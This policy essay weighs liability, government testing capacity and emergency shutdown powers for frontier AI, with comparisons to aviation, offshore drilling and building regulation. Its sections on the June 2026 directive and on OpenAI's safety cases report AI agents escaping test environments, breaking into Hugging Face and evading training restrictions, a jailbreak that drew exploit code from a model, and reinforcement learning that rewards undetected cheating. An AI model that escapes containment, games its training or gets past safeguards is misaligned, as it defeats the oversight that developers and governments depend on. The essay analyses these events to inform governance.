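Character.AI's ban on minors is a larger change, but it came a year after Garcia sued and five months after Judge Conway let her case proceed. In those five months, more families sued, the Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into chatbots and children, and California passed a law on companion chatbots. The day before the company announced the ban, two senators introduced a bill to keep minors away from such chatbots. Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators in explaining the ban. The families could fairly argue that their lawsuits helped bring on all of this attention.

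The best available comparison is with Meta, which was not a defendant in either case and had not just been sued over a teenager's death. In late August 2025 it said it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers. Reuters had published its internal rules for chatbots two weeks earlier, and a senator had opened an investigation. Since Meta announced similar changes in the same week without such a lawsuit, publicity and political pressure may explain much of what the defendants did. Three companies and a few months of announcements are too little evidence to separate the effect of the lawsuits from that of publicity and political pressure, the way Boomhower separated the effect of a bond from that of the price of oil.

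Whatever the cause, the two defendants made different changes. OpenAI tried to make its product safer for teenagers, while Character.AI stopped offering them its main product, much as DuPont withdrew from permanent implants. Outside researchers have not established whether either change has prevented any deaths.

The 2026 cases add less evidence. In April, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended, which constrained the company directly but concerned only one user. On 21 July, ten weeks before anyone sued, OpenAI told the public that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Fear of a lawsuit may still have encouraged it to come forward, since concealment would have looked terrible in court, but fear of Congress or of losing customers would also have encouraged it.

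### Rare disasters

These studies all measure things that happen often. Boomhower had records of 533 blowouts since 1990, or more than 20 a year, and thousands of rule violations. Suppose five frontier developers each have a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of causing a disaster, and a new liability law halves that chance. The expected number of disasters over ten years falls from 0.05 to 0.025. Researchers would almost certainly see no disasters with or without the law, so they could not tell whether it had worked.

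Evidence about frequent harms may not carry over to rare ones. A driller whose wells leak pays more for his next bond, so he learns what carelessness costs. A developer can keep taking the same risk of a catastrophe for years without paying anything, and its executives may conclude that there was no risk. The implant suppliers, the closest case to a large and unfamiliar liability, reacted strongly, including many that nobody had sued, but they had DuPont's example to learn from. This fits Weil's view that liability for catastrophes depends on smaller accidents coming first.

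Researchers could study those smaller accidents. If a state made developers liable for agents that escape during testing, researchers could count the escapes before and after the law and compare developers it covered with those it did not. They still would not know whether the same law made an engineered pandemic less likely, since a developer might contain its agents better without changing how its model answers questions about viruses.

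Such a study would also need a count of escapes that did not come from the developers, because a developer that had to pay for each escape it reported would have a reason to report fewer. Boomhower took his data on violations from the Texas regulator's enforcement records.

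## What a government must be able to find out

Texas could count its drillers' violations because it sent its own inspectors to the wells. A government that wants to count escaped AI agents, or to judge whether a developer was careless, similarly needs access to the models and the developer's records. It also needs skilled people with enough computing power to run their own tests, and the authority to act on what they find while there is still time.

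### One part without the others

Suppose an AI agent breaks out of its test environment once in every 10,000 runs. The developer gives a government agency full access to the model, and the agency can afford 1,000 runs at $50 each. The agency has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing at least one escape. For a 95 per cent chance, it would need about 30,000 runs, costing $1.5 million. With access but little computing power, the agency would probably report that it had found no problems with a dangerous model.

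An agency with a larger budget might see the escapes but have authority only to warn the developer. If it could ban the model but had no access and no engineers, it would have to rely on someone else's account of the danger, perhaps a competitor's.

### What liability leaves to the state

Under a liability-based approach, officials do not have to work out the right safety methods. They still have at least six other tasks.

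| Task | Access | People and computing power | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing dangerous capabilities | The model before release, with and without safeguards | Specialists in hacking and biology; computing power for many runs | To demand the model if the developer refuses |
| Receiving incident reports | Developers' accounts of what went wrong | Staff who can spot a pattern | To punish silence |
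| Investigating accidents | Logs, and the exact version of the model | Forensic engineers | To order the preservation of evidence and question staff |
| Giving courts expert evidence | The same records | People who can explain them under cross-examination | Court rules that admit the evidence |
| Checking private auditors | The auditors' files | Staff who can repeat part of an audit | To disqualify a bad auditor |
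| Stopping a release | Test results before the release date | People who can judge quickly | To block the model, subject to review |

Testing is an exception to Shavell's point that firms know more than agencies. A government laboratory can check whether a model's advice about nuclear weapons is correct, but the developer cannot easily do so because the correct answers are classified. Government tests also give courts a record of what the developer could have known, written by people who did not expect to be sued over it.

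Some developers already have to report incidents. A 2025 California law, SB 53, gives frontier developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority within 24 hours. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. A Republican introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

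The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of them. The bill exempts anything that happens during "structured testing", which is odd because developers are most likely to see the first signs of trouble during testing. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed that an agent had reached the internet without permission. If a 15-day rule had covered tests, the department would have had a report by mid-June, about four weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

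Victims could also learn from incident reports whom to sue. The Kill Switch Act would not help much, since it exempts developers' nonpublic reports from freedom of information laws and does not require the department to tell victims who harmed them. The exemption does make developers more willing to be frank, so a better compromise would be to keep the technical details secret but give each identified victim the developer's name.

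METR and Redwood Research could study the Hugging Face break-in only within the dates that OpenAI set. An official investigator could ignore such limits, but a company's staff may say less if their answers will be used in a damages suit. To address this problem in aviation, American law bars investigators' conclusions about the cause of a crash from such suits but allows their factual findings.

If private auditors check developers, the state has to check the auditors, because developers usually pay them. Suppose a careful audit costs an auditor $200,000 more than a careless one. If officials repeat one audit in five and always catch the careless ones, an auditor will be careful only if getting caught costs it more than $1 million. To repeat an audit, officials need the same skills as the auditors, and AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) warns that there are too few qualified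 auditors even for the initial audits.

### Britain, the United States and the European Union

Three public bodies do most of the government testing and supervision of frontier models in the UK, the US and the EU. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the British government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department. The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. The figures for staff, money and pay in the table are mostly from 2024 and 2025.

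| | UK AISI | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | About 40, if each costs $250,000 and Congress's 2024 money pays for nothing else | More than 125, many of them not working on frontier safety |
| Budget | About £66 million a year, plus priority use of public supercomputers | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 | Part of the Commission's budget; about €9 million offered in 2025 for outside help with safety tests |
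| Pay | Up to about £145,000 | Federal scales, which stop just below $200,000 for most staff | Ordinary EU scales |
| Legal access to models | None; developers cooperate voluntarily | None; developers cooperate voluntarily | Can demand documents and access to models |
| Authority over a release | None | None of its own | Can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model that breaks the AI Act |
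| Published tests | Regular reports, some on named models | A few, including one on the Chinese developer DeepSeek | None on a named model by the end of 2025 |

AISI has the strongest testing programme. It has reported that models are improving quickly at tasks useful for hacking and biological research, and that its testers have found ways around the safeguards of every system they tried, although this now takes them longer. But a developer that dislikes the institute's findings can refuse to hand over its next model.

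The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. Alphabet's turnover was about $350 billion in 2024, so its maximum fine would be about $10.5 billion. To impose such a fine, the office would have to defend its technical judgment against a company that pays its senior researchers several times what the Commission pays.

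CAISI has less money than AISI, and its position in the American government has weakened. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme under which developers show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the order divided the testing among several bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), rather than giving CAISI the central role. Days later, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. That month the government used its authority over a frontier model for the first time.

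### The directive of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. The safeguards are therefore nearly all that separates the public product from one that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell to everyone.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic, but the government heard about it almost by accident, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials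 on another subject, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He did, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's.

The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required a government licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by ten o'clock it had switched off both models for everyone.

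Lutnick cited export regulations in the letter but did not mention cybersecurity, according to Gizmodo. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Officials gave their reasons in public instead. David Sacks, then an adviser to the administration, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official similarly complained that the company had not taken the request seriously enough.

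Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model the company tried, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, had reproduced the code from Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the test is simple enough for a government team to repeat.

Whether suspending a model is worthwhile depends heavily on what attackers can do with other models. Suppose suspending Fable for 18 days costs the company and its users $200 million. If the suspension removes a 1-in-10 chance of a $10 billion cyberattack, it saves an expected $1 billion and is worthwhile. If attackers can carry out the same attack with a competitor's model, the suspension removes almost none of that chance, and the $200 million is wasted. An official who knows only that Fable has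 a jailbreak cannot tell which case applies.

Members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, about this in July (S&P Global, 2026). He denied that the decision rested on a phone call and said it was "based on our evaluation of the risks". When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessment was a job for another part of the department and named CAISI. He confirmed that other agencies had not conducted a review and said the law did not require one for a letter of this kind.

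The government therefore had all three parts of state capacity in June, but not in the same office. US officials had tested Fable's safeguards with Anthropic before the launch. CAISI had people who could judge a jailbreak, and the export control bureau had the legal tool. The bureau was asking Congress to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. That money covers every kind of export, but even $122 million is 12 times what Congress set aside for CAISI in 2024.

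The dispute ended after 18 days. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If that is right, it is hard to see why the old ones justified a shutdown. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear what had changed officials' minds.

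The best defence of the directive is that officials had to decide before they could be sure. They had a credible warning about a model whose developer kept the unprotected version from the public. A temporary suspension is also easier to reverse than an attack on a bank. The defence would be stronger if the officials had spent the first day running Amazon's prompts on other models. Anthropic said on the evening of 12 June it had already confirmed that GPT-5.5 had similar abilities.

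The legal basis was also uncertain. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein called it plausible. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, and the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by private letter. But a customer who uses a model over the internet never receives the model, and export controls have not traditionally covered remote use. In January, the House had passed a bill to extend them to such use. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The withdrawal left the question unresolved.

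### Whether courts can judge

Courts have more time than the Commerce Department had, but they may have less expertise. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, argues in his AI Frontiers article that it is too early to rely on liability. Safety practices are still changing, and judges without technical training could accidentally shape the whole industry with their decisions. State attorneys general would have to enforce laws about systems they do not understand. Frazier expects inconsistent results, with the greatest burden on small companies that cannot afford a compliance department. He also fears "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of improving safety. He prefers one clear set of federal rules.

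In *The case for AI liability* (2025), a reply reposted by the Institute for Law & AI, Weil agrees that governments know little about AI risk but says that this strengthens the case for liability. An agency that approves models or writes rules has to decide in advance how dangerous the models are, which even experts dispute. Under liability nobody has to settle that question, because the developer uses its own knowledge to reduce the damages it expects to pay. Weil adds that strict liability would not burden companies with a patchwork of state requirements, because it does not require them to do anything in particular.

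Weil is right that a court needs less knowledge than a rule-writer, but how much less depends on the question the court has to answer. Under a Rhode Island bill he helped design, that question is unusually easy. Suppose a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities and hides the evidence. The victims would have to prove that a human who did the same thing would be liable, and juries routinely decide questions like that. The developer would pay if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the theft or could reasonably have foreseen it.

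Victims would still need someone to read the logs and show what the user could have foreseen. A negligence suit requires more expertise, because the jury has to decide which precautions were reasonable. Weil's own proposal for punitive damages requires the most, because the jury must estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen. Frazier's objection is therefore weak against the Rhode Island bill but strong against punitive damages.

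One remedy is for the judge to choose an expert, as the Federal Rules of Evidence allow. Both sides may question the expert, and in most civil cases they share the cost. In 1996 a federal judge handling thousands of suits over silicone breast implants appointed four scientists to examine whether the implants caused diseases of the immune system. Two years later they reported finding no good evidence of it. Dow Corning, the leading manufacturer, had already filed for bankruptcy in 1995.

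Neutral experts are also hard to find. The plaintiffs in the implant cases objected that one of the four scientists had dealings with a manufacturer while serving on the panel. The problem would be worse in AI, because so many experts have ties to developers. This may be one reason judges rarely use their power to appoint experts. In a survey published in 1993, about four in five federal judges said they had never done so.

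A public body such as CAISI could keep a list of qualified people for courts to use, or lend them its own staff. But its staff would not be neutral in a case about a model they had tested before release, because a finding that the developer missed an obvious danger would suggest that the staff had missed it too. The court would need experts from elsewhere for those cases.

State attorneys general could solve part of their problem by sharing engineers. Five engineers at $300,000 each would cost $1.5 million a year, or $100,000 for each of the fifteen states that jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI. The team would be too small to test frontier models, but it could read logs and tell the states' lawyers which documents to ask for.

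### Capture and political misuse

A government that depends on developers for its knowledge may come to see risks as they do, which is known as regulatory capture. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, technical staff to work alongside official testers, and a large allocation of computing power. This would improve the tests, but it would also mean that a developer supplied the model, some of the expertise and the computing power for the tests that decide whether it can sell the model. Sacks had accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering", that is, of exaggerating dangers to get rules that suit it.

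Public money can reduce this dependence. In the earlier example, the 30,000 runs needed to find a rare escape cost $1.5 million. That is 15 per cent of what Congress gave CAISI in 2024, but trivial for the federal government. Higher pay would also help, because officials who expect to triple their salaries by joining a developer next year have a reason not to offend it.

The opposite danger is that officials use a safety power to punish a company they dislike. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic when it issued the June directive. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The administration had then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and named the company a supply chain risk, a label no American company had received before. When the directive came out, Defense Secretary Pete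 Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic.

None of this proves that the directive was a punishment. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the government also restricted access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which counts against the idea that officials were interested only in Anthropic. But outsiders could not rule out punishment, because the Commerce Department published neither its order nor its evidence. Just Security pointed out that the directive's legal basis was not public either.

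The remedies for these two dangers can conflict, because making testers less dependent on industry usually makes them more dependent on ministers. Publishing test results and officials' reasons helps with both dangers, because a developer's critics can then see whether officials were too lenient, and the developer can show when they were unfair. If the administration did tell CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, it made both dangers worse.

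### Three proposals to block or shut down models

Anthropic, Rozenshtein and several members of Congress all concluded from the events of June that the government should have the power to stop dangerous models and that a statute should define that power. Three proposals would do this in quite different ways.

Senate negotiators led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are working on the broadest proposal. Stan (2026), relaying a Reuters report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, writes that developers would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes, and that the government could block the release of models it judged unsafe. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts.

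| | Senate negotiators' draft | Anthropic's draft | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those with the most advanced capabilities | The most powerful models | Those that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year |
| When the government can act | When it judges a model unsafe; no published threshold | When there is a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage | After at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage from unintended conduct, or after a model interferes with a shutdown, hides from monitoring or escapes control |
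| What it can do | Block a release | Block a release or stop the model's use | Order limits on use, suspension or a full shutdown |
| Role of the courts | The developer can challenge the decision in federal court | A federal judge must approve first | The order takes effect at once; the developer has 60 days to appeal |
| Status | Under negotiation in September 2026, with no published text | Circulating among lawmakers in October 2026 | Introduced on 23 July 2026; still in committee on 26 November |

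None of the three proposals would clearly cover every case that a government should worry about. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security can issue an order only after an incident "has occurred". If a model that could help a terrorist design a virus has only answered questions, that probably means waiting until ten people have died, by which time the virus may be spreading. The act is better suited to misbehaving agents, because it counts as an incident when a model hides its actions from monitoring, even if nobody has been hurt. The Senate and Anthropic drafts would allow action before any harm, provided the government can show that the danger exists.

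Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in might also fall outside the Kill Switch Act, although Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident. The break-in began in a test, and one of the models involved was an unreleased OpenAI model. The government could answer that a test has to take place in a controlled environment, and that agents that have broken into another company's servers are no longer in one.

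If "such technology" means a particular model, the revenue condition would also exempt every model in its first months of use, when the least is known about it. A model released in June 2026, for example, would have earned nothing in 2025, so the act would not cover it until 2027 at the earliest. The bill lets the department change the definitions by rule each year, and the department would need to do so immediately.

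The Fable jailbreak would not have met the Kill Switch Act's conditions, because the model did not cause the required damage, resist a shutdown or escape anyone's control. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a judge that Fable created a near-term risk of a disaster, and Anthropic would have replied that Haiku could write the same code. The government would probably have lost, which might have been the right result.

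Requiring a judge's approval need not cause much delay, since judges can issue emergency orders within hours. The requirement would force officials to have their evidence ready, which is hard for a government whose testers and decision-makers work in different places. The Kill Switch Act avoids any delay by putting the order into effect before a judge reviews it. The developer has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and if the secretary doesn't respond within five days, the request fails. A mistaken order could keep a model offline for weeks before a court ruled on it.

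In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the power is much more likely to be misused than to stop an emergency. The bill's wording gives him some support, because a loss of control includes any case in which a model outside testing pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Read literally, this could cover a shopping agent that starts collecting discount vouchers for their own sake. The bill requires any order to be proportionate to the incident, but a developer that considered an order disproportionate would have to obey it while challenging it. Thierer also warns that companies might do no more than meet the government's standard. Liability partly addresses this, because a developer that has complied with every order still has to pay for harm.

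The bill's fines might also be too small to deter the largest developers. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. A model that earns $10 billion a year brings in about $27 million a day, so its developer could pay the maximum fine out of that revenue. The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction, and a developer that defied the judge would face much worse consequences, but getting the injunction would again take time.

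Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their leadership in November, wants the Kill Switch Act to pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise, he will have to reintroduce the bill.

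## Regulators that set goals instead of methods

A government would rarely use the emergency powers that Congress is debating. Most of a regulator's work is setting requirements and checking whether companies meet them. A performance-based rule sets a goal and lets the company choose the method. Experience with houses, aircraft and oil platforms suggests that such a rule binds a company only if someone independent can tell, before an accident, whether the company is meeting the goal.

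### New Zealand's leaking homes

Until the early 1990s, New Zealand's councils enforced detailed building bylaws. A 1991 act and a 1992 building code replaced them with goals. For example, roofs and outer walls had to keep out water that could damage the building. A builder could follow a published method, or persuade the council or a private certifier that another method would work.

Many builders used this freedom to build Mediterranean-style houses, with smooth plaster-like cladding and little or no roof overhang. Rain got in behind the cladding and could not drain away. Some builders had also switched to frames of untreated pine, which rots quickly when wet. A 2009 study for the government estimated that about 42,000 homes leaked and that the cost would reach NZ$11.3 billion, or roughly NZ$269,000 per home.

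The political scientist Peter May (2003), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, blamed a lack of accountability more than goal-setting itself. Councils and certifiers approved new kinds of cladding without good evidence of how long they would last. Certifiers also competed for builders' business, which gave them a reason to be lenient. Predicting from drawings whether a wall will stay dry is also harder than checking a ten-year-old wall with a moisture meter.

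Liability did little to make up for the weak checks. Developers often set up a company for each project and wound it up afterwards, so owners sued the councils, which had approved the houses and could not be wound up. A 2004 act ended private certification, required councils to qualify for the right to approve buildings, and introduced licences for builders and designers. The government also published much more detailed instructions for keeping water out, which took little effort to write because good practice was already well known.

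### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has far more engineering expertise than a New Zealand council, but it lets manufacturers do much of the checking. Its goal is for any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause such a failure. The manufacturer chooses the design and shows that it meets the goal. In 2005 the FAA expanded a scheme in which manufacturers' employees, called designees, carry out certification work on its behalf.

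The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a new software system called MCAS kept pushing the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

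MCAS could rely on a single sensor because Boeing had rated a malfunction as less than catastrophic. The rating assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the outcome catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. According to Good Morning America, the committee concluded that Boeing played down the system's novelty to avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training. Some designees raised important problems inside Boeing but failed to keep the FAA adequately informed.

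FAA investigators had already found designees promoting Boeing's interests instead of the FAA's. A settlement that took effect in 2016 barred the two most senior designees from advocating for the company. Boeing paid $12 million under the settlement, which also covered many manufacturing faults. That was about 0.015 per cent of its gross profit over the years when most of the violations occurred.

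Even when the FAA had the knowledge, it did not always act on it. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that managers sometimes overruled the agency's technical experts. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fault could cause as many as 15 more over the fleet's lifetime if it was not fixed, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

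Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the aircraft had complied with the regulations, which the committee took as proof that the system was broken. That conclusion goes too far, because under the same system U.S. airlines flew from 2009 until 2018 without a passenger dying in an accident. Delegation works tolerably for familiar technology, where millions of flights expose mistakes, but it worked badly for a new system whose main danger was known only inside the company.

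Congress changed the law in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical systems to the FAA, the FAA approves individual designees, and managers who pressure designees face penalties. Even so, a panel blew out of a MAX in flight in January 2024, after Boeing workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it.

### Deepwater Horizon

Before 2010, regulation of American offshore drilling was only partly goal-based. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) had many detailed rules about equipment but left important operations to the companies. On 20 April 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig, and leaked oil for 87 days. Hours earlier, the crew had misread a pressure test that showed the well was not sealed. No federal rule required this test or explained how to interpret it.

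Where the MMS did set goals, it often failed to check whether companies met them. Drillers had to show that the blades in their emergency valve could cut through the drill pipe. The MMS engineer who approved BP's permit later testified that he had never looked for this evidence. The agency also approved BP's plan for responding to a spill in the Gulf, which listed walruses among the animals to protect, though none live there.

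The MMS had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf. Almost half of the inspectors who answered an official survey said they had not received enough training, and some relied on company staff to explain the equipment they were inspecting. The agency also collected the government's revenue from drilling, which strict enforcement could reduce.

The Oil Pollution Act capped an offshore operator's damages at $75 million, on top of clean-up costs, but BP waived the cap. It paid individuals and businesses more than $10 billion for the spill, over 130 times the cap. By 2018, BP put the total, including the clean-up, penalties and payments to governments, at about $65 billion. A one-day delay for a further safety check would have cost about $1 million, so it would have been worthwhile if it cut the chance of the blowout by just 1 in 65,000.

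BP could not have known the exact bill beforehand, but even a tenth of it would have justified the delay if the delay cut the chance of a disaster by 1 in 6,500. Yet the presidential commission's report, *Deep Water* (2011), found that several decisions by BP and its contractors had saved time while increasing the risk. BP could pay the bill, and did, but it still failed to take cheap precautions because the people making the decisions thought the well was safe.

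The government broke up the MMS, separating safety regulation from revenue collection. New rules required the pressure test and made an engineer certify parts of the well's design. Companies also had to run a safety management programme, which the industry had kept voluntary since the early 1990s. The commission wanted the government to go further and adopt a system like the one Britain had introduced after its own offshore disaster.

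### Piper Alpha and the safety case

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people. Workers had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. The next shift, who did not know this, started the pump, and leaking gas ignited. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that such inspections were too superficial to test whether the platform was safe.

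British regulation had consisted largely of detailed rules, and Cullen thought they encouraged companies to comply without thinking about their own hazards. On his recommendation, regulations in 1992 required every operator to produce a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. On a platform it works roughly as follows:

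1. The operator identifies everything that could cause a major accident, such as a gas leak, and estimates how likely and how serious each one is.
2. It explains how its equipment and procedures control each danger, and argues that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.
3. Specialists at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator, question the argument. The operator may not run the platform until the HSE accepts it.
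4. An independent expert checks the equipment on which safety depends, and HSE inspectors compare the platform with the written case.

The "reasonably practicable" standard is stricter than the Hand formula because British law requires a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. In the earlier example, a developer would not be negligent for skipping a $20 million precaution that prevented $10 million in expected harm. But if a regulator treated costs of up to three times the benefit as proportionate, the developer would have to take that precaution. The law does not set the multiple, so the regulator needs the expertise to defend its choice.

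No fire or explosion on a British platform has since come close to Piper Alpha, but disasters of that size were always rare, so this is weak evidence that setting goals works. The death rates reported by the American commission are better evidence. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies worked in both. Differences in the kind of work could explain part of the gap.

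A written safety case can also make a dangerous system look safe. When the HSE inspected about 100 offshore installations between 2004 and 2007, it found the plant in poor condition on more than half of them, although all had accepted safety cases. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written a safety case that left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that everybody involved, including the firm hired to give independent advice, had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and the safety case had become an exercise in confirming that assumption.

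### Where the cases disagree

New Zealand's experience seems to favour detailed rules, while Britain's seems to favour goals. This is partly because builders had long known how to keep rain out of a house, so a rule could require those methods, whereas North Sea platforms differed so much that a rule suitable for one could be useless on another. This supports Weil's point that rules are good at spreading practices that already work.

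How much expertise is enough also varies across the cases. A small council needed more than it had, and so did the MMS, which could enforce neither its detailed rules nor its goals. The FAA had the experts but gave much of their work to Boeing and sometimes ignored them. An agency therefore needs experts who do the checking themselves and managers who will act on what they find. Governments have often supplied both only after a disaster, which would be too late if the harm could not be repaired.

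### Principles first, rules later

For frontier AI, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, propose starting with goals and becoming more specific as knowledge improves. A principle in their sense might be that frontier systems must be safe and secure, while a rule might prescribe the exact protocol for testing a model. They recommend three steps at the outset:

- require developers to follow high-level principles, with specific rules where these are already possible
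- have regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply
- urgently build up the regulator's own capacity, so that it can write more rules over time

They would make some requirements more specific than others. Testing requirements should stay abstract for now, because getting a model to reveal its full abilities still depends more on skill and judgment than on established methods, and the developer's staff are best at it. Reporting requirements can be specific from the start, because governments know roughly what information they need and companies have reasons to withhold it. Security requirements fall in between, because national security agencies know a lot about stopping spies but less about attacks specific to AI.

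The proposal rests on seven assumptions. The case for liability shares several of them, including that developers are best placed to invent safety practices and that their incentives differ from the public's. The most doubtful assumption is that a regulator with limited expertise can judge a company's practices better than it can write detailed rules. Finding a flaw in an argument is often easier than writing a better argument, and the HSE's assessors do this as their job. But the MMS inspectors who needed company staff to explain the equipment could do neither. Schuett and colleagues accept that an approach with more rules might be better if their assumptions are wrong.

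Their plan could also stall after the first step. A legislature can adopt principles with almost no spending, but close oversight needs money and staff every year, and the American testing body CAISI was weakened in 2026 as models became more dangerous. If the regulator never gets those resources, the result could resemble New Zealand in the 1990s, where goals were broad and nobody could check whether they were met. A legislature could reduce this risk by passing the budget in the same act as the principles and imposing a few fixed rules until the regulator is ready. One good rule would be to require tamper-proof logs of what AI agents do, because an inspector can verify them without settling deep questions about AI safety.

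### OpenAI's call for safety cases

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. During the halt, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever behavior scored well, including cheating that the scoring fails to detect.

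*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. But a leading developer was now asking for such an explanation before training could continue, when no customer had yet used the model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also still being tested.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In its guidelines, it asks for evidence on three kinds of safeguard. Training should avoid rewarding cheating, containment should keep agents off the internet, and live monitoring should catch misbehaviour and pause the run. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use by staff or customers, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.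 By November the company had extended safety reviews to those stages, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

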